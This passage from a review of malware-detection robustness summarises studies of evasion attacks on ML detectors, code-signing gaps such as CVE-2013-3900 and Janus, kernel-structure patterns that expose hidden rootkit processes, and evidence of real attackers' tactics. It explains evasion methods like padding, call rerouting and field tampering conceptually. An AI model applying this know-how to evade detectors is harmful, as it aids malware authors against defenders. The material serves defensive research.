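The results also depend on the emulator, which produced usable reports for only 78,084 of the 100,212 training files. The researchers excluded files that failed at test time. A full virtual machine would record more behaviour but need much more computing power. The experiment gives good reason to doubt this run-time stage, but a better one could change the ranking of the systems.

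### Detectors that adapt to new malware

Detectors also lose accuracy when nobody is trying to evade them, because of concept drift: new malware differs from the malware they were trained on. One remedy is to update the detector every month, which raises the question of whether a detector that stays accurate on new malware also resists changes made to evade it.

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied AdvDA, a detector that converts each program into an image. AdvDA learns from a large set of older files and a small set of recent ones. One part is trained to tell old files from new ones, while another learns features that prevent this but still separate malware from benign software. These features are meant to stay useful as malware changes.

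The older malware dated from March to May 2024. Each update used 500 labelled files from one month, and the researchers tested the updated classifier on the next month's malware. From July to December, 35% to 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before. AdvDA detected about 70% of unmodified malware, averaged over false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

The researchers then attacked the detector in two ways. A white-box, feature-space attack could slightly change every pixel of the image, but it didn't produce a working program. MalGuise, a black-box realisable attack, reroutes some of a program's function calls through added code that does nothing. The table covers the undefended detector and four of the eight defended versions. The researchers tested two pixel attacks, and the table shows the stronger one.

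| Modified files used in training | Success of pixel attack | Success of MalGuise | Unmodified malware detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Weak pixel changes, old and recent files | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Strong pixel changes, old and recent files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise, recent files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, old and recent files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

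Monthly updates gave no protection against the pixel attack. Training against pixel changes helped against that attack but helped little against MalGuise, and training on MalGuise files didn't help against pixel changes at all. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on both the model and the threat.

The MalGuise column matters more for choosing a defence, because only MalGuise produces programs that an attacker could use. Training on recent MalGuise files gave the best trade-off against it, cutting its success rate by more than half and leaving detection almost unchanged. Adding modified versions of the older files lowered the success rate by another two points, but detection fell to 31% and each update took 18.4 hours instead of 0.76.

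Training on simulated attacks worked better in the PDF experiments, where it did protect against real ones, perhaps because a PDF detector's yes-or-no features correspond to objects that an attacker can add or remove. An attacker can't make small changes to every pixel of a program's image and still have a working file.

The 12.9% success rate probably understates the danger from MalGuise. To compare the nine detectors fairly, the researchers attacked only malware that all nine had caught, including the one that detected just 31%, so the test used the files that were easiest to detect. On the same kind of test set, MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv. Li and colleagues attribute AdvDA's better result to its image network and the way it compresses features. But AdvDA and MalConv differ in their input, their design and whether they adapt, so the comparison can't show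 which difference helped.

### Separating age from packing

Testing a detector on newer malware mixes the effects of ordinary software development with those of attempts to avoid detection. Duby, Taylor and colleagues separated the two in a 2022 experiment, described in *Evaluating Feature Robustness for Windows Malware Family Classification*. Their classifiers named a malware sample's family instead of detecting malware. Knowing the family helps analysts work out what an attack was meant to do.

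Their features come from handles, the references that a running Windows program uses to access resources such as files and registry keys. One feature set counts the handles of each type. Another records the names of the files that the program maps into memory, mostly Windows libraries. The researchers ignored most other names because an attacker can easily change them. For comparison, they also used the functions that each program called, either as counts or as yes-or-no features.

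The data consisted of 1,044 malicious files from 27 families and 760 working copies that the researchers packed with UPX. The table shows F1 scores for identifying each file's family. The first column gives results for a random split of the original files. The other columns give results for newer files, packed copies, or both, with no packed files in training.

| Features | Random split | Newer files | Packed copies | Newer and packed |
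| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handle counts | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Names of mapped files | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Both handle-based sets | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Function calls, counted | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Function calls, yes or no | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Counted function calls scored highest on the random split, so an ordinary accuracy test would rank them first. Their score fell by 0.08 with age and 0.06 with packing. The score for handle counts fell by 0.03 with age and not at all with packing, which makes them the better choice in the hardest test. The score for yes-or-no calls fell more with packing than with age, the reverse of counted calls, so a feature's resistance to one kind of change is a poor guide to its resistance to the other.

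Packing affects the counts of function calls because the routine that unpacks the program makes many extra calls at startup. The routine opens few extra resources, so the handle counts stay much the same. Duby and colleagues say that packing didn't affect the yes-or-no call features either, but their figures show a fall from 0.74 to 0.68.

The packing test is easier than it looks because the packed files were copies of files in the training data. It measures whether packing changes the features, not whether the classifier can correctly label new packed malware. The test on newer files relies on compilation dates, which malware authors can forge. It also covers only the newest fifth of a small collection, about 200 original files, so a difference of 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

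UPX also wasn't designed to change handle counts. A malware author who knew about these features could make the program open extra files or registry keys, which would raise the counts without removing any function. Duby and colleagues chose features they considered hard to reduce, but their classifiers weren't monotone, so higher counts could still change the classification.

### Why researchers chose these attacks

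Most of these experiments used attacks for which tools already existed. Ponte and colleagues say they limited their attackers to what current tools can do, and they tested the 40 hand-chosen features with the same public toolkit, secml-malware. Bettaieb and colleagues ran MAB-Malware with its default settings, changing only the target model. Li and colleagues chose the pixel attack partly because existing defences for adaptive models assume it, although those defences came from image classification.

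This is a sensible way to make experiments repeatable, but it leaves large gaps. The run-time stage was not attacked, for reasons unrelated to its robustness. Attacks on run-time features exist, such as Tarallo, which modifies malware to make extra, harmless function calls. But according to Ponte and colleagues, these attacks either have no public code, work only on feature values or depend on a sandbox that its developers abandoned in 2021.

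None of these researchers weighted their results by how often attackers use each technique. This omission matters most for packing, which Ponte and colleagues describe as widely used but treat as a separate problem. Their data includes packed malware, but they didn't measure how much. A company whose incoming malware is mostly packed would learn little about its risk from tests of padding and inserted sections.

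## Integrity checks and the modifications they stop

In the experiments so far, a classifier had to recognise modified files from their contents. An integrity check detects modification directly, by testing whether data has changed since a trusted party vouched for it. Ceschin and colleagues gave appending data as an example of an attack that such checks make less of a threat. Whether the checks reduce that threat depends on who made the original file and what happens to files that nobody has vouched for.

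### What each check verifies

A cryptographic hash function H turns a file m of any size into a short value H(m), which is 256 bits long for the common SHA-256 function. Changing a single byte of the file changes the value, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same value. To check a download, the recipient calculates H(m) and compares it with the value the publisher announced. Calculating the hash requires no key, so the comparison is only as trustworthy as the announcement. If the file and its hash are on the same website, an attacker who takes over the site can replace both.

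A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key K. The sender calculates t = MAC(K, m) for the file m and sends t with the file. The recipient, who has the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the results. An attacker who changes the file can't calculate the matching code without K, but anyone who can check a code can also make one. This is fine for a company that moves files between its own machines, but a software publisher would have to give K to every customer, and any customer could then make a valid code for malware.

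To create a digital signature, the publisher signs the hash of the file m with a private key, s = Sign(private key, H(m)). Anyone can check s with the matching public key, but the public key cannot be used to make new signatures. The recipient also has to know whose public key it is. On Windows, a certificate from an authority that Windows already trusts links the key to a named company.

| Check | Who needs a key | What a match shows |
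| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash | Nobody | The file is the one whose hash the recipient already trusts |
| MAC | Sender and recipient, who share a secret key | Someone with the secret key approved these bytes |
| Digital signature | The publisher has a private key, everyone else a public one | Someone with the private key approved these bytes |

None of the three shows that a file is harmless. Microsoft's *MS13-098* (2013) makes this point about Authenticode, the signature format for Windows programs. A valid signature shows which company signed a program and that nobody has altered it since, but the program may still be unsafe to run.

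Authenticode can't hash the whole file, because the signature is usually inside it. Signing a program changes the checksum in its header, the recorded position and size of its certificate table, and the table itself, which holds the signature. The hash skips these parts and covers the rest. Windows also checks that the certificate table is the last thing in the file, so appending data after it makes the signature invalid. If the publisher pads the program before signing it, the hash covers the padding, so the signature is valid.

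### Testing the example of appended data

The argument about appended data holds when an attacker inserts malicious code into someone else's signed program and then pads the result. The inserted code alone breaks the signature, so the check exposes the file with or without padding.

In the padding experiments described earlier, however, the attackers started with malware. No trusted party had vouched for the original, so integrity checks had nothing to compare the padded version with. An attacker can leave such a file unsigned or, with a certificate, sign it after padding, which gives the padded malware a valid signature.

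Even an altered copy of a legitimate program may get through, because the attacker can delete the broken signature, leaving the file unsigned like many harmless programs. An update tool that accepts only files signed by its own publisher will reject the copy, but a person opening an unfamiliar program usually has no reason to expect a signature and so won't notice that it's missing.

Suppose 100 malicious files reach a company. Ten are altered copies of signed programs, 70 are unsigned malware, and 20 are malware that attackers signed with certificates Windows accepts. If the company blocks only invalid signatures, it stops at most ten files, and none if the attackers delete the broken signatures. If it also blocks unsigned files, it stops 80. The other 20 still run unless another defense detects them, and padding can help them evade a classifier.

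Ceschin and colleagues' example is therefore correct for a company that blocks unsigned files, except when the malware is signed. A company that checks signatures but lets unsigned files run is about as exposed to padded malware as one that doesn't check them.

### What each policy blocks

The policies in the table below treat padding, packing, adding benign content and imitating benign structure alike, because a signature check tests only whether the bytes changed after signing. Droppers have their own column because the result depends on whether the policy also checks the code inside the dropper.

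| Policy | Altered copy of a signed program | Attacker's own file, unsigned | Attacker's own file, signed after the changes | Signed dropper with unsigned malware inside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report signature status only | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Block invalid signatures | Blocked, unless the attacker deletes the signature | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Block unsigned files too, but check only the first program | Blocked | Blocked | Runs | Runs |
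| Block unsigned files too, and check all code | Blocked | Blocked | Runs | Dropper runs, malware blocked |
| Allow only chosen publishers, and check all code | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked, unless the attacker has a chosen publisher's key | Blocked, unless the attacker has a chosen publisher's key |
| Allow only listed hashes, and check all code | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

An attacker could also re-sign the altered copy with a different certificate, and it would then count as the attacker's own signed file. Only the list of hashes blocks everything in the table, but it needs a new entry for every legitimate update.

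Windows 11's Smart App Control policy resembles the fourth row. text/plain's *Smart App Control* (2026), a blog post by a member of Microsoft's Defender team, explains that the policy covers libraries and scripts as well as programs. Unsigned code can run only if Microsoft's cloud service already rates it as trustworthy. SmartScreen, an older Windows feature, checks the reputation of only the first program, and only if it came from an untrusted source such as the internet. A signed installer that releases unknown, unsigned code could pass SmartScreen but not Smart App Control.

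Padding may even work against the attacker here. If the cloud service identifies files by their hashes, every modified copy of an unsigned program is a new, unknown file, which the policy blocks.

Smart App Control starts in an evaluation mode by default, and Windows turns it on if the device seems suitable. According to text/plain, it works well for most consumers but causes too much friction for developers and companies, which often use unsigned or uncommon code. Until April 2026, anyone who turned it off couldn't turn it back on. While it is on, Defender monitors most running programs less closely, which makes signed malware a bigger concern because it passes the signature check.

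Microsoft announced stricter rules for drivers, which run inside the Windows kernel. From the April 2026 update, recent versions of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025 would by default load only drivers that had passed Microsoft's hardware compatibility programme or were on a list of reputable drivers signed under an older scheme. Windows otherwise no longer trusts that scheme.

### Bytes that the signature doesn't cover

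A signature check can also fail because the signature doesn't cover the whole file. In the case behind MS13-098, a software developer wanted to sign an installer once and produce versions that downloaded different programs. The developer stored the download address in the certificate table, which the hash excludes, and increased the table's recorded size to include it. The table was still at the end of the file, so Windows accepted the signature.

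Attackers then changed the address. The signed code read the new address, downloaded the attackers' program and ran it without checking it. Microsoft points out that the developer could have stored the address in the program's resources, which the hash covers, although each version would then have needed its own signature. The installer could also have verified the downloaded file before running it.

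Microsoft's fix for the vulnerability CVE-2013-3900 treats a program as unsigned if the certificate table contains any non-zero bytes after the signature structure. It still does not detect data hidden inside that structure.

The fix is also off by default. Microsoft (2013) planned to turn it on for everyone in June 2014, then postponed the change to August, and in July made the fix optional because it might disrupt too much existing software. With the fix on, an installer that stores data in its certificate table would count as unsigned, so company rules that allow programs from a particular publisher might block it. The vulnerability record at GCVE (2013), updated in 2026, still describes the check as optional and lists Windows 11 version 24H2 and Windows Server 2025 as affected.

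CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in January 2022. The security company Tenable recommends the stricter check in *18.4.4 Ensure 'Enable Certificate Padding' is set to 'Enabled'*, but administrators need to install an extra template before they can turn it on through Windows' central policy settings.

Microsoft and NIST, the American standards institute, also disagree about how serious the flaw is. NVD's *CVE-2013-3900 Detail* lists severity scores of 5.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 8.8 from NIST. Microsoft assumed a local attack that damages only the integrity of data, while NIST assumed an attack over a network that also exposes data and disrupts the system.

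Some bytes in a signed file can change without affecting the signature. A raw-byte model reads those bytes, so changing them could change its score. Changing them also changes the hash of the whole file, so a list of known malicious hashes could miss a new version that has the same valid signature as the old one.

Android had a related flaw called Janus (CVE-2017-13156). An Android app is a zip archive, and the original signature scheme covered the files inside the archive but not the whole archive. An attacker could therefore put executable code in front of a signed app. The app still passed the signature check, but Android's runtime ran the added code instead of the app's own. A newer signature scheme covers the whole archive.

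| Protection | Default today |
| --- | --- |
| Windows rejects a signature if data follows the certificate table | On |
| Windows rejects extra data inside the certificate table | Off |
| Smart App Control | Evaluation mode, then on for suitable devices |
| Windows restricts which kernel drivers can load | On in recent versions, from the April 2026 update |
| Android rejects apps altered through Janus | On in versions with the December 2017 security update |

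### Signature status as a feature

Where unsigned files can run, a classifier can still use signature status as evidence. Incer and colleagues' monotone classifier relies on signatures being easy to remove but hard to forge. It has one feature for each trusted signer, set to 0 if that signer signed the program and 1 otherwise, so deleting a signature can't lower the malware score.

The features can't cover every signer, because anyone can create a new key and sign a file with it. Incer and colleagues accepted only signers that had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malware in the training data, then checked by hand that each was a well-known organisation. A clean record over 100 programs gives limited assurance on its own. If 3% of a signer's files were malicious, a random sample of 100 would contain no malware about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). Someone could also later steal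 the key of a signer with a clean record and use it to sign malware.

Incer and colleagues' features count against any program without a trusted signature, including harmless software from small developers. Gimenez and colleagues instead treat the removal of a signature as a sign of tampering. This should count against far fewer harmless programs, but it doesn't help detect malware that never had a signature.

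Attackers who can't forge a signature can sometimes buy or steal the means to make one. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, used drivers signed with keys stolen from two hardware manufacturers. The LockerGoga ransomware also had a valid signature. In a classifier like the one by Incer and colleagues, an attacker with a trusted signer's stolen key can change a feature from 1 to 0. The proof depends on attackers being unable to do this.

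Unlike a change to one file, a key can be used many times, which spreads its cost over every file the attacker signs. If a certificate cost $2,000 and the attacker signed 400 files before anyone revoked it, each signature would cost $5. A signature that would be too expensive for one sample could therefore be cheap for a large campaign. To decide how much weight to give the feature, a company would need to measure what share of the malware it receives has a valid signature.

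The feature also depends on which program checks the signature. Smart App Control has stricter requirements than other parts of Windows, and it ignores certificates that only a company's own administrator has chosen to trust. At first, it also didn't support ECC, a common type of signature. The same file could therefore count as signed in one tool and unsigned in another. Developers should use the same checker when they train the classifier and when they deploy it, so that "signed" means the same thing in both.

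More detailed signature features may become outdated even without an attack. Microsoft's *Preparing the Windows ecosystem for next-generation code signing* reports that some applications failed in tests when the certificates or algorithms used to sign Windows changed, including some that required a particular algorithm or certificate issuer. Microsoft plans to start moving in 2027 to signatures that resist quantum computers. A classifier that had learned to associate today's algorithms with harmless software might then raise more false alarms.

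### Testing which fields Windows needs

Digital signatures can't protect everything a detector measures. The memory of a running operating system changes constantly, so nobody can sign its correct contents in advance. A detector that examines memory needs features an attacker can't change without causing damage. Dolan-Gavitt, Srivastava and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Signatures for Kernel Data Structures*, looked for such features by changing fields in memory and seeing what stopped working. The "signatures" in their title are patterns for recognising data, not digital signatures.

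Windows keeps a record called EPROCESS for each running process and links the records in a list. A rootkit, malware that hides its presence in the operating system, can remove its own record from the list. The process keeps running but no longer appears in Task Manager. Security tools can still find the record by searching all of memory for data in the same format. To hide from them too, the rootkit can change a field that the search relies on but Windows doesn't.

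The researchers assumed an attacker who can change any data in the kernel but not its existing code. Their method has three steps:

1. Record which fields Windows uses. The researchers ran 20 programs, including browsers, games and antivirus tools, for at least five minutes each. A modified virtual machine logged every access to the record.
2. Change the fields. For each field that Windows had accessed with every program, they paused a virtual machine, overwrote the field and let the machine continue. After 30 seconds, they checked that Windows still responded and that a test program could still accept a network connection and create a file. They then restored the machine and ran the next test.
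3. Build a pattern. They took the 15 fields that were hardest to change and looked for properties that their values shared across 184 processes on uninfected machines.

Of the 221 fields in the record, Windows never accessed 32, accessed 117 with only some programs, and accessed the remaining 72 with every program. In the second step, the researchers overwrote each of those 72 five times with each of four kinds of data, for a total of 1,440 tests. Five fields caused a failure every time, and another 12 did so in more than half of their tests. 29 fields never caused a failure, so an attacker could probably change them freely even though Windows accesses them with every program.

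The table shows how many of the five tests caused a failure for four of the fields.

| Field | Zeros | Random bytes | Random value of the right type | Value from another process | Total out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Address of the process's page tables | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Security token | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 18 |
| Pointer into the process's memory map | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
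| Process ID | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 12 |

The total measures how hard a field is to change, but not how useful it is to a detector. The memory-map pointer and the process ID both score 12. In the final pattern, the pointer must be zero or a multiple of eight in the kernel's half of memory. Copying the pointer from another process caused no failures, but the copy would still fit the pattern, so the attacker would gain nothing. Random bytes would break the pattern about 15 times in 16, and they caused a failure in every test. A detector can't check process IDs this way, because any value could be legitimate.

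The complete pattern is much more specific than any one field. Four of its 15 fields must each contain a multiple of eight that is an address in the kernel's half of memory. A random 32-bit number meets that condition one time in 16, and four independent ones all meet it one time in 65,536. Real memory isn't random, but the other 11 fields further reduce the chance of a false match.

### How well the pattern worked

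Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues compared their pattern with two existing tools, PTFinder and a scanner in the memory-analysis program Volatility. On two public test images of Windows memory, all three found every running process and raised no false alarms. The researchers then hid a process with a rootkit that set seven unneeded fields to zero, and only the new pattern found it.

The existing tools found some ended processes that the new pattern missed. Windows sets two security-token fields to zero when a process ends, and the training data contained only running processes. After the researchers removed those two fields from the pattern, it found the ended processes too, still without false alarms.

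PTFinder relied on nine fields, but only two were hard for an attacker to change. Windows never accessed three of the others, and it accessed the remaining four with only some programs. Because PTFinder required all nine fields to match, changing any one of the weak fields was enough to hide a process. MITRE's scoring method assigns the same weakness to rules that join signals with AND. An expert chose the fields, so the result is also a reason to test expert judgements about robustness where possible.

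The experiment measures how often changing one field breaks something, which is a more direct measure of resistance than the success rate of an attack on a classifier. That rate depends on the model and the attacker's search method as well as the features. Tong and colleagues later used a similar approach to find conserved features in PDF files. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues cite earlier work that altered the headers of Windows programs to find which fields the loader needs, though the aim was to make the programs smaller.

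### What the tests could miss

Five tests with each kind of data can't rule out a harmless change to a field. If 10% of a field's possible values were safe, all five random values would cause failures 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Testing every value of a single 32-bit field would take more than 680 years, even at five seconds per test. The 30-second wait after each change is less of a problem. If a failure takes longer to appear, the method wrongly treats the field as easy to change and leaves it out of the pattern, which makes the pattern less specific but not easier to evade.

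The researchers also changed only one field at a time, but an attacker might be able to change two related fields together and keep them consistent. The rootkit in the comparison didn't test this, because it changed only fields that the new pattern didn't use. It showed that the old tools were weak, but it was an easy test for the new one. An attacker could also fill memory with copies of real records, which would all match the pattern, and an analyst would have to work out which processes were real.

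The method suits kernel records better than malware files because Windows sets the format of a process record, and an attacker who wants to run a process has to follow it. A malware author writes the whole program and can usually achieve the same result with different code. Some parts of a program file still have to meet the Windows loader's requirements, and researchers could test those parts in the same way.

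Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tested only the process record, in 32-bit Windows XP, but expected the method to work for other kernel structures. Later results for Linux suggest that its success would depend on the structure. *SigGraph* (Lin, 2011) tested patterns based on field values, without selecting fields by how hard they were to change. There were no errors on Linux's process record, but for two other structures the false positive figures were 97.63% and 99.91%, and for one type of network record the patterns missed 27.9% of instances. Some structures may have too few distinctive values to make a good pattern, even if an attacker can't change any of those values.

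## Attacks observed against detectors in use

Researchers mostly tested attacks for which tools already existed, but real attackers may prefer other methods. Evidence of what attackers do comes from detectors in use, incident reports and malware collections. Much of it shows only that someone tried a technique. To show that the technique succeeded, an investigator needs to know that a working detector missed the attack and that the attack then worked as intended.

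### Looking for gradients in real attacks

Many of the strongest attacks in research use gradients, from which a white-box attacker can see how much a small change in each feature would alter the detector's score. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, asked whether criminals do the same. The idea came from a July 2022 seminar where people from industry kept saying that real attackers guess.

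The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that involved gradients. They then examined phishing, in which a fake website impersonates a real one to steal passwords or other data. A security company gave them data from its deep learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand.

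The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. This can happen without any attempt at evasion, since a new design can be enough to make a detector uncertain about a page. The researchers looked more closely at a small part of the remainder and published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), which reused those pages, lists blurry logos and added background patterns among the tricks. Apruzzese and colleagues say that such simple tactics have been around for decades and still work against modern detectors.

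Their second case study was Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries to learn how the system responds. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so spammers may not know which of their actions gave them away. An attack that needs hundreds of quick answers from a model would be hard to carry out against this system.

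The third was a 2021 contest in which teams modified phishing pages to evade a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Counting queries therefore misses a large part of the effort, the time people spend working out what to try.

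Research papers seldom measure that cost. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of the 88 about attacks on machine learning, 78 considered only deep learning. Three gave a cost in dollars, and none included human effort. The researchers quote a comment that building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common mark is the expensive part for a criminal, not calculating a modification.

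### Successful evasions are harder to find

The 9,000 samples can't show how often attackers evade the detector, partly because of how the company found them. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) describe a detector of this kind at a company they call Sigma. It compares each page with the websites of well-known brands and calculates its confidence that the page imitates one of them. The detector labels a page as phishing if confidence is high and benign if it is low, and sends only the pages in between to a queue for human inspection.

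Suppose analysts review only pages that the detector gives a confidence score between 0.3 and 0.9 for being malicious. If an attacker lowers a page's score from 0.95 to 0.6, the page enters the review queue, where an analyst may notice the trick. If the attacker lowers it to 0.2, the detector classifies the page as benign and nobody inspects it. The queue therefore includes attacks that partly succeeded but omits those that fully succeeded. If some attackers did use gradients, their best pages would be missing from it.

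This is the strongest objection to the claim that simple tricks dominate, but the evidence still has some value. Many gradient attacks make the smallest change that crosses a threshold, so some of the pages they alter would probably land in the middle range. Apruzzese and colleagues found none among the pages they examined. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove such attacks never happen, which would be hard to prove, and they call for forensic research that could recognise them.

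Later papers describe the 9,000 samples differently. Apruzzese and colleagues' slides call the detector "uncertain" about them, while Yuan and colleagues call them false negatives. This may be partly because they define the terms differently. At Sigma, the detector doesn't immediately block pages in the middle range, so users can see a phishing page that it rated somewhat suspicious. Either way, 9,000 is a count of pages, and calculating an evasion rate would also require the number of phishing pages that the detector scanned.

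Users can report some of the attacks that detectors miss. In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) studied messages that recipients at five companies reported over ten months. All the messages had passed every security layer in place. These reports are much better evidence of successful evasion than a queue of uncertain cases, but they leave out messages that also fooled the recipients.

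A phishing page that gets past the detector must also fool people. Draganovic and colleagues showed pages from Sigma's queue to 126 people without telling them the study was about phishing. Most of the pages the researchers had received from the company were poorly made, but some of the better ones fooled most participants, including IT experts.

Yuan and colleagues compared phishing pages with and without evasive changes in two studies with 235 participants each. Participants knew to look for phishing, so they probably did better than they would have in ordinary life. They recognised the real evasive pages more often than ordinary phishing pages. Of four changes the researchers made themselves, only added typos were clearly easier to notice. A blurry logo can help a page evade the detector but also make it fool fewer people. Malware has no exact equivalent, because a file can often do harm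 without looking convincing to anyone.

### Easy changes don't need gradients

Easily changed features are a weakness even if criminals never compute gradients. Adding random pieces of benign code, which requires no knowledge of the model, got almost half of the malware past Herzog and colleagues' best unrestricted Android detector.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) explains how an attacker could replace gradients with trial and error. Its gradient attack identifies promising places to change, then tries several options and keeps the best. An attacker without gradients could follow the same procedure but pick the options at random. Gradients make the search more efficient but don't determine which parts of a file the attacker can change.

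The argument against gradient attacks is stronger when attackers can't query the detector. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this argument about network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic. Outsiders normally can't query these systems or see their gradients, and dependencies between features restrict the changes an attacker can make. The paper considers blind changes, which need no knowledge of the model, a more practical threat. It also claims that no concrete evidence shows real attackers using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so the claim doesn't count as a second observation.

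A company choosing features should therefore ask which changes are easy for an attacker to make, and treat the attacker's search method as a separate question. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly argue that a defence that works only against attackers with limited knowledge is still valuable, because such attackers are more common.

### Incident reports and surveys

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed reported real-world attacks on machine learning, mostly from a list kept by MITRE. It counted a case as real only if it happened outside academia, against the organisation's wishes, and with malicious intent that caused harm or a risk of harm. Many cases failed this test, for example because researchers had attacked a production system to show that it was possible. In other cases, the defender could have prevented most of the risk without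 changing the model.

These cases show that an attack can work on a real product, which laboratory tests of a research model can't. They don't show how often criminals use it. Reports of criminal attacks are evidence of real use, but they lack detail. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* collected 32 AI security incidents and found that published reports leave out so much about the company and its system that nobody can properly investigate the attackers' motives.

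Surveys can reach companies that don't publish their incidents. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), three participants, or 2.1%, described an evasion attack they had encountered. Another nine gave answers too vague to classify, such as "brute force attacks", and four described something unrelated to machine learning, such as criminals using their computers to mine cryptocurrency. About half of the participants thought an attack on their machine learning systems within the next year was unlikely or very unlikely.

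The 2.1% is a share of survey respondents, so it can't be compared with a share of malware samples. It may be too low, because participants could report only attacks that someone had noticed. It may also overstate criminal activity, because one participant had encountered evasion during a penetration test, in which a company pays testers to attack it.

### Malware that appears on one machine

Antivirus companies can observe files on customers' computers, including many that never reach a public collection. *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* (Li, Roundy and colleagues, 2017) used data from volunteers who ran Symantec's Norton products to study singletons, which are files that appear on exactly one machine. The paper identified files by cryptographic hash, so two copies of a program that differed in a single bit counted as two files.

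Singletons made up 75% of known malware files in 2012 and 86% by 2015. Packing and encryption tools can give each victim a different file, which makes it harder to block the malware with a list of hashes or a simple signature. These tools also hide the code from analysts, so malware authors might use them even if detectors didn't exist.

Uniqueness on its own is a poor sign of malice. In 2015, 89% of all program files in the data, harmless or malicious, were singletons. Harmless singletons outnumbered malicious ones by about 80 to 1. Harmless files can be unique because Microsoft's .NET framework compiles programs separately on each machine, and because some software stores its serial number or licence key inside its own files.

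At that ratio, even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms. Li and colleagues built a detector that first filters out files resembling common harmless singletons, then classifies the rest from static features. It detected 92.1% of malicious singletons at a false positive rate of 1.4%. With 1,000 malicious files and 80,000 benign ones, it would correctly flag 921 files and wrongly flag 1,120, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

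### Testing the Symantec classifier against imitation

The researchers also tested whether malware could evade the final classifier by imitating harmless files. They compared several feature sets, the smallest of which contained only words from the file's name and folder path. A larger set added header fields and section properties, including entropy, and the largest also included imported functions. They used an SVM with every set. With the smallest set, they also used a recurrent neural network, which reads text one character at a time.

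Without an attack, adding header and section features made the SVM less accurate than it was with file names alone, so anyone choosing features by ordinary accuracy tests alone would have rejected them. Under attack, the SVM with those features did considerably better than either model that used only file names.

The largest feature set performed best with and without an attack. On files left after the first filtering step, it detected 83% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, while the neural network detected 76% at a false positive rate of 5%. When the attacker could change 5% of the features, its AUC fell to 0.92 and the neural network's fell to 0.857. With 10% of the features changed, the AUCs were 0.88 and 0.78, respectively.

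This supports choosing features for their resistance as well as their accuracy, but the attack was simulated. The malware came from customers' machines, but the imitation changed only the feature values, not the files themselves. The simulation also treated every change as equally difficult, although an attacker can rename a file much more easily than remove an import that the malware needs.

Two further details affect the comparison in opposite directions. The attacker had more freedom against the full feature set because the limit on changes was a percentage of the features. A 10% limit allowed about 30 changes to the 300 file-name features but about 130 to the full set of nearly 1,300. However, the attack mainly changed yes-or-no features and left numerical ones, such as file size and entropy, largely alone. Padding a file can change both its size and its entropy, so the header and section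 features may be easier to exploit than the results suggest.

Even changing a file name can have a drawback for an attacker. Li and colleagues point out that malware often uses a name that tempts people to open it, so an attacker who picks a duller name to evade the classifier may infect fewer people.

### How common each technique is

The Symantec study is useful evidence that packing was widespread. Li and colleagues say that most malicious singletons used packing or other obfuscation, but they don't give a percentage. Their other figures describe how varied malware was, which is related to packing but doesn't measure it. The table puts these beside a phishing figure that Ceschin and colleagues cite, and all four are now historical.

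| Quantity | Data and period | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known malware files that appeared on one machine | Norton users, 2012 | 75% |
| Known malware files that appeared on one machine | Norton users, 2015 | 86% |
| Malware families that appeared only as singletons | 800 families among Norton users, eight months of 2014 | 31% |
| Phishing emails blocked by Gmail that differed from day to day | Gmail, cited in 2020 | 68% |

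None of these figures measures the share of samples that used packing, padding, droppers or sandbox avoidance. The 86%, for example, is not the share of malware that was packed, because a virus that copies itself into other programs creates a new file each time without packing anything. One family in the Symantec data, W32.Neshuta, infected every .exe and .com file on a machine.

The count for each technique also depends on how it is measured. Compressed or encrypted code has high entropy, but so do compressed images stored inside an ordinary program. Extra bytes at the end of a file may be padding or data that an installer needs. A static count of droppers would miss those whose contents are encrypted, while a sandbox would find only those that release their contents during the test.

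Malware that avoids sandboxes is especially hard to count. Li and colleagues list functions that malware imports unusually often, including IsDebuggerPresent, which checks whether a debugger is attached to the program, and Sleep, which makes a program wait. These functions can help malware resist analysis, but harmless programs use them too, and a count based on imports would include some of those. Counting samples that do nothing in a sandbox would also produce false positives, because some samples are broken.

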